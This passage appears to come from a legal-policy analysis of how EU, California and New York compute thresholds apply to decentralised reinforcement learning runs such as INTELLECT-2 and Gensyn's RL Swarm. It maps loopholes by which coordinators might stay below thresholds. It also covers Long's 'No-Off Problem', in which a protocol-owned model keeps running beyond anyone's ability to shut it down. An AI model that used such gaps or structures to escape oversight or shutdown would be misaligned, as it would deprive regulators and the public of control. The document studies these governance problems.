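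This leaves the boundary between a dataset and a step in a training loop unclear. A coordinator could generate a very large batch of rollouts with a fixed policy, train on it for weeks and then repeat. Each batch would look more like a dataset than a step in a loop. Erben and colleagues don't specify a number of rounds at which one becomes the other. The Commission's rule avoids the problem for private data, because it counts the compute used to generate the data in both cases.

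### Fresh rollouts, stale rollouts and SYNTHETIC-2

Fresh rollouts easily meet the second condition of the test. Slightly stale ones fail it on the most literal reading, because they depend on an earlier state of the policy. But that reading would exclude most of the rollouts in runs like INTELLECT-2, where the trainer used rollouts from policies two or more steps old. It would also reward coordinators for small delays that barely affect the result.

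Erben and colleagues' fuller description of the category includes processes "intrinsically linked to the training loop", which covers stale rollouts much better. AlphaGo Zero is also evidence that stale rollouts can be part of the training loop, because DeepMind trained it on positions from its most recent 500,000 games, many of which were played by older versions of the network.

A practical limit would be the coordinator's own staleness cut-off, such as INTELLECT-3's maximum of eight successive policies. It is reasonable to treat a rollout as part of the training loop while it is recent enough for the trainer to accept.

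SYNTHETIC-2 is the opposite case. Prime Intellect had contributors generate its worked solutions with DeepSeek-R1-0528, an existing open model, and used several smaller models to measure the tasks' difficulty. None of these models learned from the results during the run. The company intended the solutions for later supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and the difficulty ratings for choosing reinforcement learning tasks. Any developer could use the solutions or the ratings.

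Under the Joint Research Centre study's test, the compute used to generate SYNTHETIC-2 would not count toward the training compute of a model trained on it. The Commission's guidelines would also exclude this compute, but only because the dataset is open. If Prime Intellect had kept the solutions private and trained a model on them, the compute used to generate them would count under the guidelines but not under the test. The compute that DeepSeek used to train its own model would not count in either case, because the Commission separately excludes the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train another.

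The table summarises the most likely treatment of each kind of computation.

| Computation | EU 10²³ figure | EU 10²⁵ threshold | Joint Research Centre study's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private rollouts that the trainer uses | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private rollouts that the coordinator filters out | Unclear | Counts | Probably counts |
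| Rollouts that the coordinator publishes during the run | Probably counts | Disputed, but probably counts | Counts |
| Private dataset from another model | Probably doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count |
| SYNTHETIC-2 | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

### The 20% cut-off

Erben and colleagues would also spare developers from tracking minor items in detail. A developer could certify that the techniques it had not itemised together made up less than 20% of total training compute, and leave them out unless the authority asked for them. Erben and colleagues chose 20% by rounding up the typical discrepancy between two ways of estimating a model's compute.

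The cut-off works badly for rollouts near a threshold because it exempts items based on their share of the total, regardless of how close that total is to the threshold. In case A, the rollouts are about 25% of the total, so the coordinator would have to track them even though the model is far below 10²⁵ FLOP. In case B, they are only about 12%, so the coordinator could leave them out even though they take the model over the threshold.

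The authority can ask for the missing figures, which reduces the problem, but only if it has some reason to ask. Small amounts of compute can also matter for capability. Erben and colleagues estimate that Tülu's preference tuning took about 5×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the model's original training, and the model's average score still rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The Commission did not adopt the cut-off. Its guidelines allow a margin of error in the total, but that is not permission to omit a known item.

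Industry practice offers limited further help in deciding whether a volunteer's discarded rollout belongs in a legal total. Erben and three colleagues report that their analysis agrees with many of the measurement practices that the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, set out in 2024, but agreement on general methods doesn't settle that question. One of the four, Jaime Sevilla, directs Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models, though they do not write on behalf of their employers.

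### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. Reinforcement learning is therefore in the statute itself, whereas in Europe the case for counting it relies on a general phrase in a recital and on non-binding guidelines.

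The natural reading of the statute is that computing "for" reinforcement learning includes both generating rollouts and updating the model, since the method cannot work without attempts to learn from. A developer could argue that only the updates train the model and that generation merely prepares the data, but nothing in the wording suggests such a split. Discarded rollouts probably count for the same reason, although California has no equivalent of the Commission's example of the 100 samples.

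SB 53 has no exclusion for public data, so publishing the rollouts would not reduce the total. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate datasets like SYNTHETIC-2 counts, because the statute does not mention synthetic data, and a developer who trains on a dataset from another model could plausibly say that generating it was not part of any training run. The European rule is stricter than the Californian one for private datasets generated by another model, but for rollouts from the developer's own run, the Californian rule is at least as strict and harder to avoid.

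California's reference to integer operations closes another possible gap. Some machines run models faster by storing the weights as integers, and contributors with gaming cards have good reason to do this. The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", which clearly covers lower-precision floating-point arithmetic but less clearly covers integer arithmetic.

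Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it close to SB 53. The arguments about California's wording should therefore largely apply in New York when the duties there begin on 1 January 2027. California may change its definition of "frontier model", since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update it. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

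## Is the coordinator the developer of everything the contributors computed?

In a run like INTELLECT-2, the coordinator is the best candidate for the developer of nearly everything the contributors computed. Prime Intellect controlled the tasks, the rewards, the choice of rollouts and the trainer, and it released the model under its own name. Any contributor could have replaced another, but without Prime Intellect there would have been no policy to run or model to release.

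The purpose of compute thresholds supports the same answer. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical rollouts, but one generates the rollouts on its own chips and the other has volunteers generate them. The models are equally capable, so a rule that gave them different compute totals would reflect who owned the chips rather than what the models can do.

### Rented machines and paid nodes

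Developers who rent chips from a cloud company already count that computing as their own. The hardware-based estimate in the AI Office's April 2025 draft does not depend on who owns the chips. Erben and colleagues treat the cloud customer as the one training the model and the cloud company as a source of evidence about that customer. They suggest that regulators could check a developer's declared total against a cloud company's records, or require cloud companies to identify customers with access to computing above a set amount.

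Grail's miners are in a similar position to a cloud provider, but Grail pays for valid rollouts and leaves miners some freedom in how to produce them, whereas a cloud customer pays for machine time and chooses the program. Grail's arrangement is closer to piecework than to rental. Miners can't produce these rollouts in advance and offer them for sale, because the rollouts have to come from the coordinator's latest policy. The coordinator is therefore ordering work for its own training run, even though it could argue that it merely buys data and that a buyer isn't the maker of what it buys.

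Payment is a poor test of who is responsible for compute. SYNTHETIC-2's contributors could rent their chips from Prime Intellect. A payment test would assign the compute on those chips to the contributors, even though Prime Intellect supplied the chips, set the work and received the results. It would also lower a coordinator's total just because its helpers asked for no money.

### The EU definition of a provider

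The EU AI Act attributes computation to a model regardless of who performed it. Any rollouts that count are therefore part of the model's total, and the remaining question is who is responsible for the model.

That party is the provider, which Article 3(3), as quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, defines as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Prime Intellect meets the "develops" condition because it designed the run and operated the trainer. A coordinator that also outsourced the trainer would still have had the model developed. In one of the Commission's examples, actor B develops a model on behalf of actor A, and A is the provider when it places the model on the market. *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* (2025), a summary of the draft by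 the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, concludes that a developer working for a customer is not the provider.

In another of the Commission's examples, which is closer to a swarm, different individuals or organisations develop a model for a "collaborative or consortium", which places it on the market. The provider is then "usually the coordinator", though it might be the collaborative or consortium itself, depending on the case. The Commission kept this example almost unchanged from the AI Office's draft.

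The example assumes that the group releases the model. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 itself, so the case for treating the coordinator as the provider is stronger for INTELLECT-2. Treating the group as the provider matters more when the group is a legal entity. If volunteers join a foundation that owns the weights, and an engineer on its staff manages the run, the foundation is a better candidate for provider than the engineer.

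All of this applies only if someone places the model on the market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge. The Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as one example. A company that releases its weights for free probably meets the condition, but a group of hobbyists without a business might not, so their model could have a coordinator but no provider.

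### Control of the weights

The Commission writes in a footnote to the guidelines that control over a model's weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. The footnote addresses a narrower question than the one here, which is whether the original provider or an outsider made the modification. Its example is fine-tuning through an API, an online interface to a model. Typically, a customer sends training examples, and the company that owns the model runs the updates and keeps the new weights.

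Contributors resemble a customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's API, since both send data to someone else who updates the model. Contributors usually have less influence, because the API customer chooses the examples and the purpose of the training, while INTELLECT-2's contributors couldn't choose their problems. If control of the weights makes the company responsible for the customer's fine-tuning, it also makes the coordinator responsible here.

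Control must mean more than having a copy of the weights, because every INTELLECT-2 contributor had to download the policy to run it. But only Prime Intellect could decide which weights became the next policy and which became the released model. The AI Office has since taken a similar position in a 2026 Q&A. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties for a modified model may depend on the level of modification and on operational control over the result.

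### Starting from someone else's model

If the coordinator also trained the base model, the European guidelines treat any later development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that such development never creates a new model. The coordinator has to keep monitoring the model's total training compute, which includes the contributors' rollouts.

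Prime Intellect, however, started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which made it a downstream modifier. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission calls this an exceptional situation.

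INTELLECT-2's training used about 0.3% as much compute as its base model's pre-training, far below the threshold. Prime Intellect was clearly the coordinator, but it was probably not a provider under the final guidelines.

In hypothetical case A, counting the rollouts can determine whether the coordinator becomes a provider. The base model took 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is about 1.17×10²⁴. The whole reinforcement learning run took 1.5×10²⁴, or 43% of the original compute, while the coordinator's updates alone took only 8%. If all the rollouts count, the coordinator becomes a provider, even though the model's total compute is only half of 10²⁵.

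Discarded rollouts could change this result. The Commission's narrow definition of training compute applies to models without systemic risk. If that definition excludes rollouts the coordinator filtered out, and most of the contributors' work went into them, the compute counted for the modification could fall to about 10% of the original model's training compute, well below the criterion.

A modifier may not know the original figure. Providers must record their computational resources in documentation for the authorities, but the Commission's FAQ does not list that figure among the information they must give to companies building on the model. Providers of open models are often exempt from both kinds of documentation. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed number:

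- If the original model has systemic risk, the criterion becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP.
- Otherwise it becomes a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²² FLOP.

For a base model trained with 9.0×10²⁴ FLOP, the ordinary criterion would be 3.0×10²⁴ FLOP, about ninety times the lower figure. A modifier of such a model therefore has good reason to estimate the base model's training compute. It can do so for many open models, because the developer has published the number of weights and training tokens. INTELLECT-2 would have stayed below even the lower figure.

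Anyone who becomes a provider in this way has limited duties if the model has no systemic risk. The technical documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary need only cover the data used for the modification.

### The gap below one third

In case B, the reinforcement learning takes about 17% as much compute as training the base model did, well under a third, but it raises the model's total above 10²⁵ FLOP.

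Under the guidelines, the coordinator in case B would not normally become a provider. The original developer isn't responsible for the later run either, because the coordinator wasn't acting on its behalf. This could leave a model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk with nobody required to assess that risk. The coordinator in case A, however, could become the provider of a model with less than half as much compute.

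The gap is fairly narrow. Let $B$ be the base model's compute and $M$ the modification's, both in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap requires

$$B < 10,\qquad M \le \frac{B}{3},\qquad B+M > 10.$$

A coordinator who modifies an existing model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the base model's training compute. The ordinary 10²⁵ FLOP threshold then applies to the combined total, because the Commission also counts the compute behind any weights that a developer builds on. A modification that stays within a third can still take a model from below 10²⁵ FLOP to above it, but only if the base model used more than 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP, and the total will be below about 13.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

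Several modifiers in a row could add even more compute, if each compares its work with the model it received. Three modifiers, each adding just under a third of the compute already used, could take a model from 9×10²⁴ to about 21×10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission doesn't explain whether the "original model" in such a chain is the first one or the previous one.

A coordinator could point out that the guidelines' provisions on systemic risk cover modifiers only if the model they started from already had systemic-risk status. It could also cite the Commission's FAQ, which ties provider status "specifically" to the one-third figure. But that figure is only indicative in the guidelines, and the condition behind it includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could find such a change in case B without amending the guidelines. A court could go further, because Article 3(3) has no exception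 for small modifications and, under recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning an existing model can produce a new one.

The gap therefore exists in the guidance, but less certainly in the Act. A coordinator in case B would be unwise to rely on it without first asking the AI Office.

The one-third criterion also suits reinforcement learning poorly. The Commission justifies a relative threshold on the grounds that larger models need more compute to process the same amount of data. That explains why a larger model should have a higher threshold, but not why smaller modifications should rarely matter. Tülu's preference tuning, for example, improved the model with a tiny fraction of its original compute.

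Raising the main threshold would only move the gap. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the gap would affect base models between 7.5×10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

### The April 2025 draft

The AI Office's consultation draft would have closed this gap. It presumed that a modifier was a provider with systemic-risk duties if the combined total passed 10²⁵ FLOP and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original model's total. The AI Office reasoned that the original provider would never have assessed systemic risks, since its model was below the threshold. The modifier would have had to assess the whole modified model, not just its own changes.

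| Situation | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider modifies a model without systemic risk | Provider above about 3×10²¹ FLOP | Provider above a third of the original's compute |
| An outsider modifies a model with systemic risk | Systemic-risk duties above about 3×10²⁴ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties above a third of the original's compute |
| An outsider's work takes the total past 10²⁵ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties, if the outsider knows or should know the original's total | No specific rule |
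| The original provider keeps training its own model | A new model above the same fixed limits | Always the same model |

The Commission does not explain in the final guidelines why it dropped the rule on combined totals. It may have considered the rule unnecessary, since the ordinary threshold already applies to anyone who counts as a provider. That reasoning would hold only for modifications above a third.

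Under the draft's lower limit of 3×10²¹ FLOP, attribution could have mattered for INTELLECT-2. On the high estimate, the trainer's updates took 2.2×10²¹ FLOP, which is under the limit. Adding the contributors' rollouts at the reported ratio brings the total to 1.2×10²², four times the limit. Prime Intellect would then have been presumed a provider only because the contributors' compute was counted. If generation took only a third as much arithmetic as the updates, the total would have been about 2.9×10²¹, just under the limit.

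Notification is also difficult when training passes from one developer to another. Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer give a first notice when it has finalised its compute allocation, typically three to four weeks before training, and further notices after training and when the model is final. This suits a company that books its chips in advance. A coordinator that accepts whatever contributors offer makes no such allocation, and the base model's developer can't give notice of another developer's later run. Erben and colleagues say that when a modified model becomes a new one needs further discussion. A coordinator could adapt their scheme by giving its first notice when it sets a target number of rollouts and by including the base model's compute in its forecast.

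### California's "frontier developer"

California's SB 53 applies a test to the person as well as the model. In the statute's text, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train it to meet the 10²⁶ specification. A model total above 10²⁶ therefore doesn't make the coordinator a frontier developer unless the coordinator "used", or intends to use, that much computing power.

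The definitions section doesn't define "person", but a company like Prime Intellect would fairly clearly count as one. A coordinator that runs the trainer has "trained" the model, and one that starts a run and leaves the work to others has "initiated" the training.

Whether donated work counts as the coordinator's depends mainly on the words "has used" in the definition. The definition doesn't mention ownership, payment or a contract, and people can use things they neither own nor pay for, such as a borrowed car. A coordinator could argue that the contributors used the computing power, while the coordinator used only their rollouts. But the computing power must be used "to train the frontier model", and the contributors' machines were working on that model's training at the coordinator's request. The argument fits a developer better if they download a finished dataset that someone made for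 another purpose.

The coordinator could also point out that California adds the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, when deciding whether a developer is "large", but has no similar provision for computing power. This could suggest that one person's computing never counts as another's. But a rule for combining separate businesses is weak evidence about how to treat work that one party commissions from another. Contributors aren't affiliates merely because they take part in a run, so their revenue would stay out of the $500 million test even if their computing counted.

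Suppose a coordinator pre-trains a model with 0.90×10²⁶ operations and then runs reinforcement learning with another 0.20×10²⁶, of which contributors perform 0.16×10²⁶. The model's total is 1.10×10²⁶, which makes it a frontier model. If donated computing didn't count as used by the coordinator, the coordinator would have used only 0.94×10²⁶, and the model would have no frontier developer. A court would have good reason to reject a reading that lets a developer avoid its duties by accepting donated computing.

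The case is harder if someone else trained the base model. The original run still counts towards the model's total, but a coordinator that downloads the base model and adds 0.20×10²⁶ operations has, in the ordinary sense, used only that amount. One could argue that the coordinator also used the earlier compute by building on the weights, and that the test for the developer refers back to a specification that includes the original run, but the wording doesn't settle the matter.

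Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Californian and New York laws, advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them. If the narrower reading of "used" is right, California has a wider gap than Europe, because its law would not apply to any outsider whose own work stays below 10²⁶ operations.

Because the definition includes the words "intends to use", a coordinator that plans a sufficiently large run becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. Its duties therefore begin before most of the rollouts exist. A coordinator that openly invites contributions without setting a target might not show that intention, but it would still qualify once it had used enough computing.

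### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in amended form in March 2026, defines a frontier developer in almost the same way, but several of its other details matter for donated computing.

According to Cooley, the original version covered a model only if its compute cost more than $100 million, with an exception for models derived from another frontier model. A coordinator with enough volunteers might have exceeded 10²⁶ operations while spending far less. The amendment removed the cost test, so the number of operations now matters regardless of who paid for them.

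The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also defines "person", which SB 53's definitions don't. The term includes joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert". If a coordinator and its contributors form such a group, all their computing belongs to the group, whether or not the coordinator "used" the donated computing. It is then harder for the coordinator and contributors all to avoid the threshold, but the coordinator's individual responsibility is less clear.

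The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. If generating rollouts is part of developing a model, a single contributor in Brooklyn might bring an otherwise foreign run under the Act. New York's accredited universities are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, so a university coordinator could be exempt while a company running the same project would not be.

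The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which New York defines by the same revenue test as California. A small coordinator could be required to file a transparency report and incident reports but not face those penalties for failing to file them.

### Hardware, contracts and knowledge

Prime Intellect had less control than a cloud customer normally has, because it could not prevent a contributor from switching off a machine, changing its software or leaving. But the duties attach to the model, and the coordinator can keep the model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if it stops issuing tasks in time. Work already in progress may add a little compute, so a careful coordinator would stop early.

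The absence of a contract is a better objection when the coordinator's status depends on having "had" a model developed, since that phrase suggests a commission. It matters much less when the coordinator runs the trainer, because the coordinator then develops the model itself. SB 53's definition doesn't mention contracts. INTELLECT-2 also required contributors to register and penalized bad work, so the arrangement was more formal than a gift of files.

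A coordinator may also have little money. Erben and colleagues count it as an advantage of compute thresholds that they focus regulation on the developers with the most resources, because compute tracks cost. Donated computing weakens the link between compute and cost, so a small non-profit could face duties that lawmakers designed for large companies. This is a fair objection to the burden on the coordinator, but not to attributing the compute to it, because the donated computing still contributes to the model's capabilities. California and New York address the problem by reserving their heavier duties for developers with high revenue. The objection is stronger under the EU AI Act, which has no such revenue test for systemic risk.

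The most practical objection is that the coordinator doesn't know the total, because it sees the rollouts it receives but not the machines that produced them. Under the EU AI Act, however, a model falls into the systemic-risk class as soon as it meets the condition, whether or not the provider has noticed. The Commission accepts any method of estimation that providers judge accurate to within 30%. The phrase "has used" in SB 53 doesn't depend on knowledge either. A coordinator who made an honest and careful estimate would have a good argument for leniency over a late notification, but not for leaving the rollouts out of the total.

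Some of what contributors compute should still not be attributed to the coordinator. A contributor who saves rollouts and later trains a private model on them is doing that training for itself, and the coordinator neither asked for it nor controls the result. The same applies to computing that a contributor does after the coordinator closes the run. It is less clear whether to attribute rollouts that the coordinator requested but never received, perhaps because a connection failed. They were part of the effort to train the model, but they contributed nothing to the model itself, and the coordinator might not know they existed.

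## Could the contributors be responsible, or nobody at all?

An individual contributor almost never reaches a compute threshold alone. In hypothetical case B, a thousand contributors take the model past 10²⁵ FLOP, but each performs only 1.23×10²¹, about one eight-thousandth of the threshold. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, based on figures in Long's (2024) *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. One chip would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed, and more than 10,000 years at 3% of that speed.

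A large group could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in months. According to Long, the volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2×10¹⁸ FLOP per second in March 2020, with over two million devices. At that rate, the network would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 96 days, and the average device would contribute less than 5×10¹⁸. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's raw figure directly to AI, which is a very different workload. An AI training run would probably take longer, but each device's share would be just as small.

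Paid contributors do more, but not nearly enough. Grail's top miner produced about 7,000 rollouts every six minutes for a model with 1.5 billion weights. If each rollout had 1,000 tokens, a year at that rate would take about 1.8×10²¹ FLOP, a fiftieth of the lowest European figure.

Holding contributors responsible is also legally difficult, because the thresholds apply to models and a contributor usually has no model. Someone who only generates rollouts places nothing on the market in the EU, and in California computing power alone doesn't make anyone a frontier developer.

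The exception would be a very large data-centre operator. Long points out that owners of big clusters can also join decentralised runs. If one of them used more than 10²⁶ operations to generate rollouts for someone else's model, it would exceed California's threshold for computing power. It could still argue that it hadn't "trained" the model, because someone else ran the trainer.

### What could join the contributors' shares

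Shares are easiest to add up when one person controls several machines, because even fifty machines under fifty account names are still one person's computing. Gensyn lets users of its RL Swarm software link several machines to one email address, which would make the addition easy, but a user can appear to be several people by registering several addresses.

A shared plan links the contributors more weakly. Everyone who joined INTELLECT-2 knew that the rollouts would train one model, so they had a common purpose in a loose sense. But each of them accepted Prime Intellect's open invitation separately and didn't need to agree on anything with the others. They might still count as one group under New York's wider definition of "person", but that group would also include the coordinator, who is much better placed to carry out the group's duties.

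Paying contributors in ownership would connect them more closely to the model. A miner who earns a fee for each valid rollout is a supplier and keeps the fee whether or not the model succeeds, whereas a contributor with a share of the model profits from everyone else's work as well as its own. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI projects, assesses ownership, governance, incentives and computing as separate dimensions of decentralisation. Ownership and governance matter most for responsibility, because a project can spread its computing over thousands of homes while one company keeps the model.

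Contributors' shares of the compute shouldn't be added together just because the contributors know what the work is for. An electricity company may know that a data centre trains AI models, but nobody would add up the computing of all the company's customers for that reason. Knowledge is more relevant to whether a contributor should have some smaller duty of its own.

### Duties for large paid nodes

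The operator of a large paid node can calculate its own FLOP more accurately than the coordinator can, because it has downloaded the policy, so it can count the weights, and it knows how many tokens it has generated. If the operator is a business with a known address, a regulator can inspect it. It would be reasonable to require such an operator to keep records of the models it runs, give its FLOP totals to the coordinator and stop work when an authority orders it to.

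The case against wider duties for contributors is that they, and volunteers especially, see only prompts and weights. Contributors can tell from the weights how large the policy is, but not how much compute was used to train it. A volunteer doesn't know how many others are taking part, which rollouts the trainer will use or what the coordinator will release. Volunteers may not even know what their work is for, because generating a rollout for a mathematics problem is the same operation as answering a user's mathematics question, and a dishonest coordinator could present one as the other.

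In some designs, contributors would see even less. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that divides a model into blocks and gives each machine one block to train. In its shared run, six chips trained three blocks, and a coordinator averaged the updates and assembled the model. The test was small, with all six chips in one machine, and the chips shared the work of updating the model instead of generating rollouts. But a contributor to a larger run like this would never need to hold a complete model, so it could not test one for dangerous abilities.

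Provider-style duties therefore make little sense for contributors of any size. A contributor can't assess the risks of a model that somebody else is still changing, and a thousand partial reports would be less useful than one from the coordinator. Record-keeping duties for large paid contributors are easier to defend, because they would only have to record what they already know.

### Peers that train their own models

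This reasoning relies on having a coordinator to take the main duties. Gensyn's RL Swarm has no central trainer, since each peer trains its own model. In the method that Amico and colleagues describe, a round works as follows:

1. Each peer draws some questions with checkable answers and has its model write several attempts at each.
2. It shares some or all of the questions and attempts as plain text, with the correct answers and instructions for checking them.
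3. It builds a training set from its own rollouts and a selection of other peers'.
4. It scores the attempts itself and updates its own model.

The peers exchange text rather than weights, so their models can differ in size or design. A peer does not have to train at all, and Amico and colleagues note that even a human could supply answers.

The experiment trained eight copies of a model with half a billion weights for 2,000 rounds. Each copy learned from eight questions per round, with eight attempts at each. When all eight questions were a copy's own, the total reward across the group was 562. When four came from other copies, it was 1,093, 94% more. With six from other copies, the total fell to 946 and the copies' performance swung up and down.

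Some of the gain probably came from filtering rather than sharing. The peers that shared could discard other peers' uninformative rollouts before choosing which to use, while the models that trained alone had to use everything they generated. In Gensyn's public demonstration, where peers chose at random without this filter, one small model still benefited from the swarm after about 175 rounds, but a stronger model did about as well alone as in the swarm.

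In such a swarm, each peer controls its own weights, so it is the developer of its own model. Gensyn wrote the software, offered models suited to each machine and ran a "judge" that tested the participants' models. But it was more like a toolmaker than a coordinator, because it did not decide which rollouts a peer learned from or control the updated weights.

The amounts of compute are also tiny. If each attempt in the experiment had 500 tokens, one peer's training took about 2.6×10¹⁷ FLOP. The European criterion for a modifier is a third of the base model's compute, which would be roughly 1.8×10²² FLOP, assuming that the Qwen team pre-trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens like the larger models in its family. That is about 70,000 times what the peer used. Nobody crosses a threshold, but this isn't a problem because the experiment produced only small, weak models.

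### Counting a shared rollout

Shared rollouts would cause more trouble with large models, because one rollout can train many of them. In the experiment's most successful setting, the eight peers together generated attempts at 32 questions per round, but their training sets contained 64 in total, because each peer used four questions of its own and four from others. If each model's total includes every rollout it learned from, the totals add up to twice the number of rollouts actually generated.

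Who crosses a threshold can depend on the counting method. Suppose four peers start from copies of a base model that took 8.80×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Peer A has the most hardware and uses 0.45×10²⁴ FLOP on rollouts, while B, C and D use 0.05×10²⁴ each. Half of the rollouts are useful, and each peer trains on all the useful ones, using 0.90×10²⁴ FLOP for updates.

| How the rollouts count (totals in 10²⁴ FLOP) | Peer A's model | Each of the other three | Models above 10²⁵ |
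|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for the model of the peer that generated them | 10.15 | 9.75 | One |
| In full, for every model that learned from them | 10.30 | 10.30 | Four |
| In equal fractions, for the models that learned from them | 9.85 | 9.85 | None |

These totals assume that the peers are providers, which modifications of this size would not normally make them under the one-third criterion.

Counting the rollouts in full for each model best fits the purpose of a threshold. The four models have learned from the same material and should be about equally capable, so they should have about the same total. This method counts 2.40×10²⁴ FLOP across the four models for rollouts that took only 0.60×10²⁴, but that matters only to someone who adds the models' totals together. The European Commission already accepts counting the same compute more than once for base models, whose pre-training counts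 towards every model that other developers build on them.

European law might still produce the first row. If anyone can join the swarm and read its rollouts, each peer could invoke the Commission's exclusion for publicly accessible data. A peer would have a stronger case than a coordinator, because it received most of the rollouts from strangers. The Joint Research Centre study's test also supports counting once, since another peer's rollouts do not depend on the state of the model that learns from them. However, counting once leaves a loophole. If peer A generated rollouts but trained no model, its 0.45×10²⁴ FLOP would not enter any total.

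Assigning each model a fraction of the generation compute avoids both the repetition and the loophole, but it lowers each model's total as more peers join. If four models trained on the same rollouts and four more joined them, each model's share of the original generation compute would halve, though the first four would be no less capable. A participant could lower its total by registering peers that exist only on paper.

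### Protocol Learning

A swarm could also train one large model that its members own together. Long, who works at the start-up Pluralis Research, calls this Protocol Learning. Contributors would receive shares in proportion to the computing they supplied. These shares would be transferable credentials for using the model, so contributors could sell access. The model would stay divided among many machines, and nobody could extract a working copy for less than the cost of training it again. Long proposes this for training in general, not only for reinforcement learning.

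Long first argues that volunteers cannot compete on scale. Meta planned to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, with a combined peak speed almost 300 times that of the volunteer project Folding@home. But Bitcoin's paid miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as those chips would at full power. This is good evidence that payment can attract a huge amount of hardware, though contributors would have to buy different equipment because mining machines don't do the arithmetic that AI needs.

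Long also argues that shared ownership would make advanced AI safer:

- Power would be less concentrated in a few companies and countries.
- Pooling resources would weaken the race between developers, since cooperation would produce larger models than any one of them could train.
- The training data and methods would be public, so a developer could not hide harmful behaviour in the model.
- Nobody could take the weights away and strip out the safeguards, because changes would need the owners' collective approval.

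The last two benefits depend on the design working as intended. Long leaves the method for making a model unextractable to later work and acknowledges that no existing system has all the properties needed for training at this scale. Contributors with more computing power would still have more influence.

Long identifies the "No-Off Problem" as the main risk. A company can shut down its own servers, but a protocol's model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, the participants would have to withdraw at about the same time, and newcomers would have to refuse to replace them. The more valuable the model, the more money each of them would give up by staying out. Long considers an emergency measure in which outsiders join the run and submit bad updates. That might work if the protocol checks contributions only occasionally. If it checks them almost perfectly,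 the remaining option may be to physically disrupt the communications network.

This case is much harder for compute thresholds than RL Swarm. The compute is easy to count because there is one model with one large total, but an owner of 0.1% can neither test the model nor switch it off.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish *distributed* training, in which one organisation coordinates machines in several places, from decentralised training in their strict sense, which has no such organisation. A regulator can deal with the organisation that coordinates distributed training, however far apart its machines are. In decentralised training, they see "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

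They also write that a network can remain centralised because one server combines the updates or because an organisation assigns and monitors the work. INTELLECT-2 was centralised in both ways. RL Swarm removed the central server, but Gensyn kept some control over assigning and monitoring the work through its software and accounts. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised, though some developers had made this their goal.

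They think publishing a model's weights is less of a problem for oversight, because running a powerful model for many users still takes specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. A network that pools its members' machines could remove that point of control too. They don't conclude that governments should prevent this. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, and think intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind and society develops adequate defences.

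### Ooki DAO

US courts have already considered what happens when an online project has no company behind it, in cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that runs a project through software on a blockchain, and its members usually hold tokens that let them vote.

The company bZeroX ran trading software on the Ethereum blockchain until August 2021, when it transferred control to what became Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to shield the business from regulation. In 2022 the CFTC sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform.

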